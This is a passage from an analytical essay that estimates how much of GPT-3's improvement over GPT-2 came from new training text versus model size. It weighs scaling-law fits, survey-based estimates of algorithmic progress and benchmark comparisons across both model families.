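We can now separate the length of the training run from the supply of text and fill in all four combinations. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and trains on 131 billion tokens, drawn from 10 billion unique ones. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trains on 300 billion tokens. For simplicity, the calculation treats all 300 billion as unique, although only about 240 billion were, which changes the results by less than 0.005 nats.

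| | Unique tokens | Effective tokens | Effective parameters | Fall in loss from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 billion | 94 billion | 1.34 billion | – |
| GPT-2's size and run length, new text | 131 billion | 131 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.035 |
| GPT-3's size and run length, GPT-2's text | 10 billion | 141 billion | 3.2 billion | 0.110 |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 300 billion | 85 billion | 0.310 |

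For a model of GPT-2's size, replacing every repeated token with a new one lowers the loss by only 0.035 nats, or 11 percent of the full gain, because training repeatedly on the smaller collection already provides most of the benefit of a larger one. Increasing the model size and run length to GPT-3's without adding new text produces 36 percent of the gain. The remaining 53 percent appears only when new text is combined with the larger model and longer run.

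The but-for contribution of text is therefore large. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on WebText, 64 percent of the gain (0.199 of 0.310 nats) would have disappeared. Text's Shapley value is 38 percent. The pattern is similar to that in the worked example with Kaplan's formula, where text's share was 18 percent if it came first and 76 percent if it came last, although Muennighoff and colleagues used different runs, text and a different formula.

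The effective sizes in the table explain most of the 0.199 nats. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters count as 85 billion when it trains on its own text but only 3.2 billion when it trains on WebText alone, and that difference accounts for 0.158 nats. The other 0.041 comes from the declining value of repeated tokens, since the thirtieth pass over a page adds less than the first. So under this law, the main problem with reusing WebText would have been that it was too small for most of the model's parameters to be useful.

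The length of GPT-2's training run is unknown, but it affects only the percentage. The 0.199 nats come from comparing two versions of GPT-3, so they stay the same however long OpenAI trained GPT-2. If GPT-2 went through WebText just once, the total gain becomes 0.551 nats, and 0.199 is 36 percent of it. The credit would then go to the longer run, and new text alone would contribute nothing, because a run of 10 billion tokens can't use more than the 10 billion already in WebText.

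### How far the repeated-text law can be trusted

These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the law. The largest model Muennighoff and colleagues used in the fit had 9 billion parameters, about a twentieth of GPT-3's size. None of their runs was close to the case of GPT-3 on WebText, where the model would be more than 340 times the best size for its text. A 9-billion-parameter model would be that oversized only with about 500 million unique tokens or fewer, a twentieth of WebText.

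The result also depends on the rule for surplus parameters, and the runs do not settle what that rule should be. Muennighoff and colleagues tried several versions on the same 182 runs. In one of them only repeated tokens lose value, while parameters always count in full. Its decay constant for tokens comes out at 2.9 instead of 15.4, so repeats become worthless much sooner. The four cases then look quite different:

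| | Both lose value | Only repeated tokens lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in loss explained by the fit (R²) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| New text alone | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| GPT-3's size and run length alone | 0.110 | 0.247 |
| Everything | 0.310 | 0.387 |
| Text's share if added first | 11% | 25% |
| Text's share if added last | 64% | 36% |

The version without surplus parameters fits only slightly worse, and it nearly halves the share of the gain that would have been lost without the extra text. The interaction shrinks from 53 percent of the gain to 11 percent.

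A third version uses the exact sum of the series instead of the exponential approximation and fits slightly better than the other two (R² = 0.81). Muennighoff and colleagues preferred the approximation because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. In the exact version, a repeated token loses only about 1 percent of its value per pass, while surplus parameters lose about a third of their value for each multiple of the best size. Text's share of the gain is then about 15 percent if text is counted first and a little over 70 percent if it is counted last.

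So the same runs are compatible with repeated tokens losing their value quickly or hardly at all, as long as the rule for parameters compensates. The two versions that fit best both give text a large but-for share. That is some reason to believe the share is large, but the R² values don't justify a stronger claim.

Another reason to suspect that the law underestimates the loss of GPT-3 trained on WebText is that, under the law, surplus parameters and extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a large model may memorise its training text and get worse at everything else. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens, those with more than 2 billion parameters had a clearly higher loss than those with between 200 million and 1 billion. They excluded such runs from the fit where they could identify them, and noted that the law considerably underestimates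 the loss when training fails in this way, which happened to some models after 44 passes.

Without new text, GPT-3 would have needed 30 passes through WebText. If it had started to memorise the text, the but-for contribution of new text would have exceeded 0.199 nats. But OpenAI could have limited the harm by stopping early or training a smaller model, and Muennighoff and colleagues defend their formula on these grounds. They also expect that stronger regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) would prevent the harm, but they do not show this.

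### How stable are the fitted constants?

The simpler Chinchilla law has been checked much more, and the results are not reassuring. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original losses, so they recovered them from the chart file. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its point, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the point's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly.

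Most of the misfit came from rounding. The paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file had 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, rounding β down makes the text term about 13 percent too large for 100 billion tokens.

The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped before it reached the best answer. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped too early. They confirmed this after the replication appeared. The early stop also explained their narrow margins of error. They reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

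Because of these faults, the original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with the Hoffmann team's other two methods. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is still compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

Some of the constants remain very uncertain. In the refit, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. If the five outlying runs are included, B becomes 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the runs hardly determine it. Yet in the table of shares above, B grows thirtyfold from the top row to the bottom, while text's share only falls from 62 to 54 percent.

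This happens because B and β compensate for each other. The runs show roughly how large the text term is at the token counts the models were trained on. A larger B with a larger β can give nearly the same values over that range and differ only outside it. GPT-2's 10 billion or 131 billion tokens and GPT-3's 300 billion all lie within the range of the original experiments. As a rough check, we can vary β by two standard errors in either direction in the refit while holding the text term's value at 100 billion tokens fixed. Text's share then ranges from 53 to 60 percent if GPT-2's D is 10 billion, and from 15 to 17 percent if it is 131 billion.

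Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found the law more robust than its critics had feared. The model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those they calculated from the models' dimensions. They fitted the law with three sets of sizes, and none of the five constants changed significantly.

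They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model, up to about 40 million, moved α from 0.199 to 0.481, while B and β stayed within their margins of error. This is a severe test, because the smallest model had only 42 million parameters. But errors of this type do occur, because researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues left them out. In our calculation, such an error would barely change the fall due to text but would change the fall due to parameters, so the share due to text would change even with the same text.

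GPT-3's size is the weaker part of the calculation. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 is about eleven times larger than any model in the Chinchilla experiments, and its training compute was about 100 times the largest budget in the runs that compared different model sizes at equal compute. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested how well the law extrapolates to larger compute budgets. The law described the equal-compute runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When they fitted it only to the lower-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute, its predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap in compute grew.

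The five outlying runs raise a similar doubt. They had the fewest tokens per parameter, less than 0.4, and some had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain why. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and a single pass through WebText would have given it 0.06. The additive law therefore did worst when models had few tokens per parameter, which is where we would need it to predict what GPT-3 could have learned from GPT-2's text.

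### When different laws fit equally well

Better fitting can correct a program that stops too early, but it can't help when several quite different sets of constants fit the same runs about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that this is common.

They illustrated the problem with ten artificial measurements of loss at different amounts of compute, with 2 percent random noise. Two curves fitted these points almost equally well, both within 1 percent of the smallest possible error. But when extended to 300 times the largest measured compute, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75.

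Mlodozeniec and Frei then studied four real sets of training runs, including 123 runs from the Chinchilla experiments. They fitted the five-constant law to each set in the usual way, by starting a search from many different points and keeping the best result. They then looked for other values of the constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and kept the two versions of the law whose predictions differed most at 300 times the largest compute in the set, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The two versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs.

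Some of this disagreement comes from the usual search. Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a slower program that divides the possible constants into regions, works out the smallest error that any constants in a region could have, and discards the regions that can't contain the best answer. It showed that the usual search had ended with errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. Starting the search from more points generally narrowed the disagreement. But the artificial example shows that ambiguity can remain even when the search gets close to the minimum error. For the real runs, the factors of 14 to 146 are also lower bounds, because Mlodozeniec and Frei lacked the compute to search exhaustively for the most extreme laws.

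Three hundred times the largest compute budget in the Chinchilla runs is 9 × 10²³ operations, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. So GPT-3 is roughly as far from those runs as the point where these disagreements arise. GPT-3 used about 270 to 3,500 times as much compute as GPT-2, depending on the length of GPT-2's run, so a disagreement of 14-fold or more is a substantial part of that difference.

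Mlodozeniec and Frei did not calculate shares for text and parameters, and a law can be wrong about the total loss while dividing the gain sensibly. But they compared laws only along a line where parameters and tokens grow together. Laws that agree there can still divide the gain differently, because growth in one input can substitute for growth in the other, as Kricheli and colleagues showed. So the stability of text's share across the four sets of constants in the table above is weaker evidence than it looks. All four use the same formula and essentially the same runs, and nobody chose them to show how much equally good answers might differ.

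A figure such as "62 percent from data" therefore needs to be reported with at least three assumptions: whether GPT-2's repeated tokens count, how long its training run was, and whether the law lets a model be too large for its text. The third decimal place of β matters much less. When repeats are valued by the law of Muennighoff and colleagues, text's but-for share ranges from 36 to a little over 70 percent across the versions compared here, and the share from new text alone is never more than 25 percent.

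## What do studies of hundreds of models attribute to data?

The scaling laws above come from experiments in which one team trained every model in much the same way. Researchers can also collect the results that many laboratories have published and fit one formula to all of them. Ho and colleagues did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the final version of their paper, more text accounts for 38 percent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2, and 30 percent of the improvement from the same transformer to GPT-3.

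These figures imply that text contributed less than 30 percent of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3, about half the share calculated from the Chinchilla law with each page of WebText counted once. But text, model size and methods all improved together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate in a survey.

### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues gathered about 400 models with a perplexity score on the Penn Treebank or on either of two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. They tested 25 of these models themselves and found published scores for the rest. The analysis also needed each model's publication date, number of parameters and training set size, and 231 models had all of these. Because similar models from one laboratory are not independent evidence, the main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, which removes about 50 more.

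They then took the Chinchilla law and added the date:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters and D the size of the training set. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The constants a and b set how fast each shortage shrinks over time with N and D held fixed. Ho and colleagues describe this as growth in "effective" parameters and "effective" data. If b is positive, one token in 2020 improves a model as much as several did in 2015, because laboratories have learned to get more out of each token.

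The value of a token grows by a factor of e^(b/β) each year. In the final version of the paper, b = 0.038 and β = 0.030, so each token becomes about 3.5 times as valuable every year. The estimate of a, the corresponding constant for parameters, is almost exactly zero.

Ho and colleagues' scaling law leaves out E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because their data were too noisy to estimate it.

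They chose this formula after comparing about 90 variants, some with different exponents for each test and some with exponents that changed over time. They fitted each variant to all the models except one, predicted the missing model's score, and repeated this for every model. This procedure, called leave-one-out cross-validation, penalises formulas that fit the known scores closely but predict new ones poorly. The variant they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out scores. Another variant predicted slightly better, but it needed two more constants and gave a separate rate of progress for each test.

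Cross-validation is a good way to choose a formula for prediction, but it is less helpful for estimating how much each input contributed. When several inputs grow together, formulas that attribute the gains to different inputs can predict new scores about equally well. Several of the rejected variants explained between 88 and 91 percent of the variation.

Finally, Ho and colleagues used the fitted law to predict the perplexity of pairs of models, then used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement among the inputs.

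### The shares for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The starting point for the relevant comparisons is a 2018 transformer by Baevski and Auli, the earliest in the sample with the same general design as the GPT models. Ho and colleagues released a first version of their paper in March 2024 and presented a revised one at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The two give different shares:

| Improvement from the 2018 transformer | Version | More parameters | More text | Efficiency |
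|---|---|---|---|---|
| to GPT-2 | March 2024 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| to GPT-2 | NeurIPS | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| to GPT-3 | March 2024 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |
| to GPT-3 | NeurIPS | 63.1% | 29.7% | 7.4% |

(The efficiency column combines gains in the use of parameters and of text. The NeurIPS table omits the former as almost always zero.)

The revision moved six to eight percentage points from text to parameters. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues added a warning that the shares are "for illustrative purposes only", because they use only the best estimate of each constant. The 90 percent interval for the text exponent runs from 0.020 to 0.050, so the shares must be quite uncertain.

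Neither version has a row for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the other two rows put a limit on it. The share for the whole stretch from 2018 to GPT-3 is roughly an average of the shares for its two stages, weighted by how much each stage improved the score. Text had 38.2 percent of the first stage and 29.7 percent of the whole, so it must have had less than 29.7 percent of the second. If the two stages were equally large, text's share of the second would be about 21 percent, or about 26 percent with the March figures. (This is approximate, because Shapley shares of perplexity do not add up exactly from one stage to the next.)

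The paper's abstract concludes that the increase in compute contributed more than better algorithms did, and the body of the paper puts compute's share at 60 to 95 percent. This is not evidence that compute mattered more than data, because compute here includes both parameters and training text. The 95 percent for GPT-2 is the sum of 56.8 percent for parameters and 38.2 percent for text.

In the survey, D is the size of the training set, regardless of how many times the model went through it. Ho and colleagues also tried counting repeated tokens and reported that their main result, the rate at which algorithms improve, stayed broadly the same. They did not recalculate the shares, but in the March version, counting repeats raised the parameter exponent from 0.068 to 0.135 and lowered the text exponent from 0.040 to 0.024. A change of that size would very probably reduce text's share, as it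 did under the Chinchilla law.

The survey's law is additive, like Chinchilla's, so it cannot represent an interaction between model size and text. If the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured is real, the survey's 21 to 30 percent would be a poor estimate of what GPT-3 would have lost without its new text.

### Better text, or better use of text?

The effect of OpenAI's improved corpus might seem to belong in the efficiency column. GPT-3's filtered web pages and books differed in kind from the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, and a model should learn more from each token of better text.

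Ho and colleagues say their model can't separate the effect of better data from that of better training methods. If one laboratory removes the junk from its training set while another improves the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and both now reach the old loss with half the tokens, each improvement appears in the formula as the same doubling of effective data.

There is a further problem for anyone interested in a particular model. Efficiency in this law depends only on the date, so all models published on the same day are equally efficient by assumption. The 7.4 percent for GPT-3 is the average trend of the whole field multiplied by the time since 2018. It would have been the same if OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on unfiltered Common Crawl. (The table also lists GPT-3 under 2021, although Brown and colleagues published their paper in 2020, so the trend may have had a little too long to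 run.)

The choice of tests adds to the difficulty because two of the three consist of Wikipedia articles, which OpenAI excluded from GPT-2's training text but included in GPT-3's. Ho and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 whose perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.27 to 5.59 when its makers included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources without increasing the total amount of text. They therefore expect GPT-2 to look worse in their data than it should. The formula has no term for the kind of text, so an effect like this is counted in the constants for model size, amount of text and date.

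These estimates can hide a change of design in the same way. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and the most successful type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). For the step from a 2016 LSTM to the 2018 transformer, the NeurIPS table attributes 82.6 percent to parameters, nothing to text and 17.9 percent to efficiency. The zero for text is reasonable if both models learned from the same benchmark text. However, the main formula could account for the transformer, the most important change of architecture in the period, only through the two years between the models.

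Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of better algorithms and larger scale are hard to separate because laboratories introduced both at the same time. The effects of parameters and text are hard to separate for the same reason, since a laboratory that could afford a much larger model usually trained it on more text.

### Did laboratories with better methods use less text?

A year later, Whitfill (2025) raised a more specific objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. Laboratories probably know how good their methods are when they choose how much text to use. If so, the fitted exponent for text is biased.

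Whitfill starts from the assumption that every model of a given date is equally efficient, which would mean that in 2025 Anthropic, xAI and university groups all had equally good algorithms. He adds a term ε for how far a laboratory's use of text is above or below the average for its date. To keep the algebra short, he also supposes that parameters are unlimited and that the loss has no floor. Taking logarithms then gives

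ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

The survey records L, D and Y, but nobody can look up ε in a paper. If ε is unrelated to D, leaving it out does no harm. If the two are related, the fit credits D with some of what ε did. In a large sample, the estimated exponent approaches

β × (1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

where V is the variation in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time. If laboratories with good methods also have large datasets, the covariance is positive, the exponent comes out too high and text gets too much credit. If they have small ones, the exponent comes out too low and text gets too little.

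Whitfill gives a plausible explanation for either case. A company with a strong engineering team may be good at both collecting text and using it. But a company with much better methods than its rivals could release the leading model after training it on a modest amount of text, and would have little reason to pay for more.

He compares the survey with experiments for a hint about the direction of the bias. Hoffmann and colleagues and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent from runs with fixed methods, so this kind of selection could not arise. He puts their result at about 0.37, while the March version of the survey has 0.04. The yearly rate of progress is b/β, so an exponent nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If 0.37 replaced the NeurIPS version's 0.030 and nothing else changed, a token would become about 11 percent more valuable each year, instead of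 3.5 times as valuable.

He also ran a simulation with the survey's dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The usual method estimated 16.5 percent when ε and ln D had a correlation of 0.5, and 93 percent when the correlation was −0.5. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he let laboratories differ. He also calls the factor of nine "very much a first-pass argument", since the results of the survey and the experiments could differ for many other reasons.

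His caution seems right, because selection alone would have to be extraordinarily strong to turn a true exponent of 0.37 into 0.04. The ratio Cov(ln D, ε)/V would have to be about −0.89, so among models of the same date, a laboratory with ten times the text would typically get only about an eighth as much from each token. Some trade-off of this kind is plausible, but it is hard to see why it would cancel nearly all the benefit of a larger dataset.

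The two exponents also describe different curves. The 0.37 from the experiments describes how fast the loss approaches a floor of about 1.8 nats, while the survey's 0.04 describes how fast part of the loss falls towards zero. Under the refitted Chinchilla law with unlimited parameters, the simplified case Whitfill uses, the loss falls from 2.28 to 1.95 nats between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens. A formula without a floor could match that drop with an exponent of only 0.05, close to the survey's figure. The match is worse for smaller datasets, which are common in the survey, since the same calculation gives 0.14 between 100 million and 10 billion tokens. The missing floor could therefore explain much of the gap between the exponents, but probably not all of it.

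Ho and colleagues doubted that the floor mattered, because adding one barely changed their exponents. But in the March version, the fitted floor was almost exactly zero, so they had in effect fitted the same formula again. Their preferred explanation was that their data made it hard to tell small exponents from large ones. About 80 percent of the models whose compute they knew used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² operations, a range in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws have similar slopes. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³ operations, about thirty times the top of that range.

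If there is a bias in the direction the experiments weakly suggest, the survey understates the share of the gain due to more text. But nobody has corrected the table for such a bias, and a bias in the parameter exponent could have the opposite effect.

Anson Ho returned to the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that the research group Epoch AI published in February 2026. He accepted that the equal-efficiency assumption was "clearly false" and called Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought that laboratories need several times less compute each year to reach the same ability, because different methods led to similar conclusions and individual comparisons supported them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute.

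A footnote in the essay also weakens the survey's evidence about text. The survey's fit attributed most of the progress in efficiency to better use of data and very little to better use of parameters, which would be consistent with the view that better text was responsible. But Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this split, while the overall rate of progress was much more stable.

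### A method that works better at scale

Studies of this kind usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. The measure also applies to better datasets, so very different improvements can be compared on one scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that switching to the transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9.6, with a 90 percent interval from 4.3 to 34.5.

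A single number like this is adequate only if the gain is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised) that the gain from the transformer differs between them. They trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and recorded how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats.

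Experiments tested other changes by removing them one at a time, including newer activation functions, ways of marking word order and methods of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Each change was worth less than a doubling of compute. In a small model, these changes and the transformer itself were together worth 7.9 times the compute, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. The newer components helped large and small transformers about equally.

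Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The total gain over an LSTM at that compute was a factor of 3,360. The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and text for another 3.7. These two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains as compute increases.

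This is a large extrapolation, because none of the transformers had more than 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-2's size. A small change in the LSTM's slope would also change the multipliers a great deal. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking is more believable than the factor of 352.

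GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers with nearly the same architecture, so comparing only these two models attributes the whole improvement to parameters, text and compute. But the return on the extra compute depended on the architecture. In the small runs, the transformer needed about 27 times as much compute to get from 3.4 to 2.5 nats above the floor, and the LSTM needed about 100 times as much. (The first figure follows from the transformer's reported exponent of 0.093, and the second from the two ratios above.) If those slopes held at larger scales, 260 times the compute would cut a transformer's loss above the floor by about 40 percent, and an LSTM's by about 31 percent. Nearly a quarter of the apparent gain from scale would then have depended on the transformer architecture, which OpenAI had already adopted for GPT-1.

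The opposite error is also possible, where algorithms get credit for gains that depended on more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Researchers discover a new design when the largest training runs use 10²² operations, and at that size it saves only about a tenth of the compute, a gain of 1.1. Laboratories then increase their compute a thousandfold, and the measured gain rises to 4. Counting the whole factor of 4 as algorithmic progress would credit the design with an improvement that would not have happened without the extra compute.

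The credit given to algorithms depends on what one compares, just as the credit given to text and parameters does. Gundlach and colleagues compare the same series of ever larger models with both LSTMs and ordinary transformers. The models all use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The measured gain from algorithms grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

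Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a given amount of compute, developers should train smaller models on more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably count this as an algorithmic improvement because it takes no extra compute, but the improvement consists of using more text. A study that counts the gain as algorithmic will therefore give data a smaller share than one that counts it as data, even if they agree on every measurement. The finding came too late for GPT-3, which was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, close to what the older Kaplan law recommended.

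Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with different datasets. They consider published estimates of the gain from better text too uncertain to include in their total. That total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated, and they name data selection as one of several things that might explain the difference. They also trained their LSTMs and transformers on plenty of web text for models of that size. The experiments therefore provide evidence about architecture, but they can't show how much a shortage of text would have hurt GPT-3.

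### The early GPT models and those of 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and GPT-3 about 15 months apart, which left little time for better methods to contribute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, so 15 months of progress would be worth a bit less than a fourfold increase in compute. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed, which would make it less than twofold over the same period. OpenAI's actual compute grew by between 260 and 3,600 times. Scale was therefore the main thing that changed, even allowing for the wide uncertainty in Ho and colleagues' halving time, which has a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. How to divide the effect of scale between parameters and text remains an open question.

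Algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own record of training losses in December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, six years later. OpenAI may have increased its training compute by that much between GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone.

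Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. This rate is not directly comparable to the one in Ho's survey, because it is based on benchmark scores and so includes some of the gains from training done after a model learns to predict text, which Ho's survey leaves out.

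GPT-3 was a scaled-up GPT-2, as OpenAI described it, so Kaplan's later statement does not show that GPT-3's improvement in 2020 came mainly from better algorithms.

Text can still be important even if the statement is true, because researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for every improvement that doesn't come from more compute, including better training data. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho argues that the bulk of recent progress under this name probably came from data, as developers replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and text written by other models. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. At his best guess of a tenfold gain each year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. His two explanations are better data and methods that improve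 with scale. He thinks both matter, but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers.

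## What do the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families show when one input is held fixed?

OpenAI trained smaller versions of both models, and one of them, GPT-3 XL, nearly fills a missing cell in the four-cell table. It has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, but was trained on the same text as the full GPT-3. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 XL therefore shows roughly how much the new text improved a model of GPT-2's size, and the step from GPT-3 XL to the full GPT-3 shows how much a larger model added with that text. On four tests that researchers ran on both generations, the first step made up about half of the total gain on two, 13 percent on another and none on the last.

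Neither family includes a 175-billion-parameter model trained on WebText. The two families can therefore provide an estimate of how much changing only the training text would have improved GPT-2, but not of how much worse GPT-3 would have been if it had been trained on WebText.

### Eight sizes of GPT-3

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture. Because the number of tokens never changes, training compute is proportional to model size, and both grow 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. These are some of the scores Brown and colleagues reported:

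| Parameters | LAMBADA, correct | LAMBADA, loss in nats | TriviaQA, correct | Two-digit addition, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million (Small) | 42.7% | 2.92 | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| 350 million (Medium) | 54.3% | 2.21 | 16.3% | 4.1% |
| 760 million (Large) | 60.4% | 1.88 | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion (XL) | 63.6% | 1.69 | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 1.39 | 51.6% | 11.9% |
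| 13 billion | 72.5% | 1.27 | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 1.10 | 71.2% | 100.0% |

In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the passages were chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess that word. TriviaQA contains factual questions, which the models answered without consulting any documents. The prompts included 64 worked examples for TriviaQA, 50 for the sums and none for LAMBADA. The loss column is the logarithm of the published perplexity on LAMBADA. It covers only the last word of each passage, so it is not comparable with the average losses in earlier sections. For ordinary held-out text, Brown and colleagues plotted the loss and found that it followed a power law in training compute, with at most a slight departure.

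A larger model helps a great deal when the text stays the same. Nobody published GPT-2's scores on TriviaQA or addition, but they can't have been below zero. So at least 95 percent of the improvement in two-digit addition, and at least 55 percent of the improvement on TriviaQA, must have come between GPT-3 XL and the full GPT-3. Both of those models had the same text, so extra text alone did not produce those gains, though the larger model may still have needed the text to make them.

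### Four sizes of GPT-2

Radford and colleagues trained four models on WebText, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity on LAMBADA fell from 35.1 for the smallest to 8.6 for the largest, which is a drop in loss of 1.40 nats, or 0.38 nats per doubling in size. In the GPT-3 family, loss fell by 0.36 nats per doubling between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, the largest GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest, and GPT-3 XL answered 5.7 times as many as GPT-3 Small. Up to about 1.5 billion parameters, increasing model size therefore helped about as much on WebText's 40 GB as on GPT-3's far larger corpus, as one would expect if WebText was not yet too small for the model.

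The two families also offer a rough test of the interaction between text and model size, because their four smallest sizes nearly match. Kaplan's formula, with 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, predicts that the extra text lowers the loss by 0.03 nats for a model with 125 million parameters and by 0.13 nats for one with 1.5 billion. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's advantage over the GPT-2 model of similar size instead shrinks as the models grow, from 0.64 nats to 0.54, 0.51 and 0.46. (GPT-3 XL's smaller size explains part of the last drop.)

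This is weak evidence against an interaction, since the gaps also reflect every other change OpenAI made between the two families. Accuracy on the same test also shows the opposite trend, with GPT-3 Small 3.3 points behind the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-3 XL 0.4 points ahead of the largest. We can't infer much from either trend about a model with 175 billion parameters.

On the Penn Treebank, doubling GPT-2 from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered its perplexity from 40.3 to 35.8. If the loss had kept falling by the same proportion with each further doubling, a model of GPT-3's size would have reached a perplexity of about 18. GPT-3 scored 20.5, so its result does not by itself require a contribution from new text, though text may still have contributed. The extrapolation assumes that WebText would be enough to train much larger models and that the loss can keep falling without limit,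 and the gains from each doubling were already shrinking within the GPT-2 family.

### Tests that both papers report

Several tests appear in both papers, which lets us compare the two steps directly:

| Test | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | GPT-3 XL (1.3 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Share of the gain reached by GPT-3 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, correct | 52.7% | 63.6% | 76.2% | 46% |
| CoQA, score out of 100 | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 | 39% |
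| Winograd, correct | 70.7% | 76.9% | 88.3% | 35% |
| Natural Questions, correct | 4.1% | 9.7% | 29.9% | 22% |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 | 71% |

(Winograd tests which noun a pronoun refers to. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The GPT-3 scores for Natural Questions and translation use 64 worked examples.)

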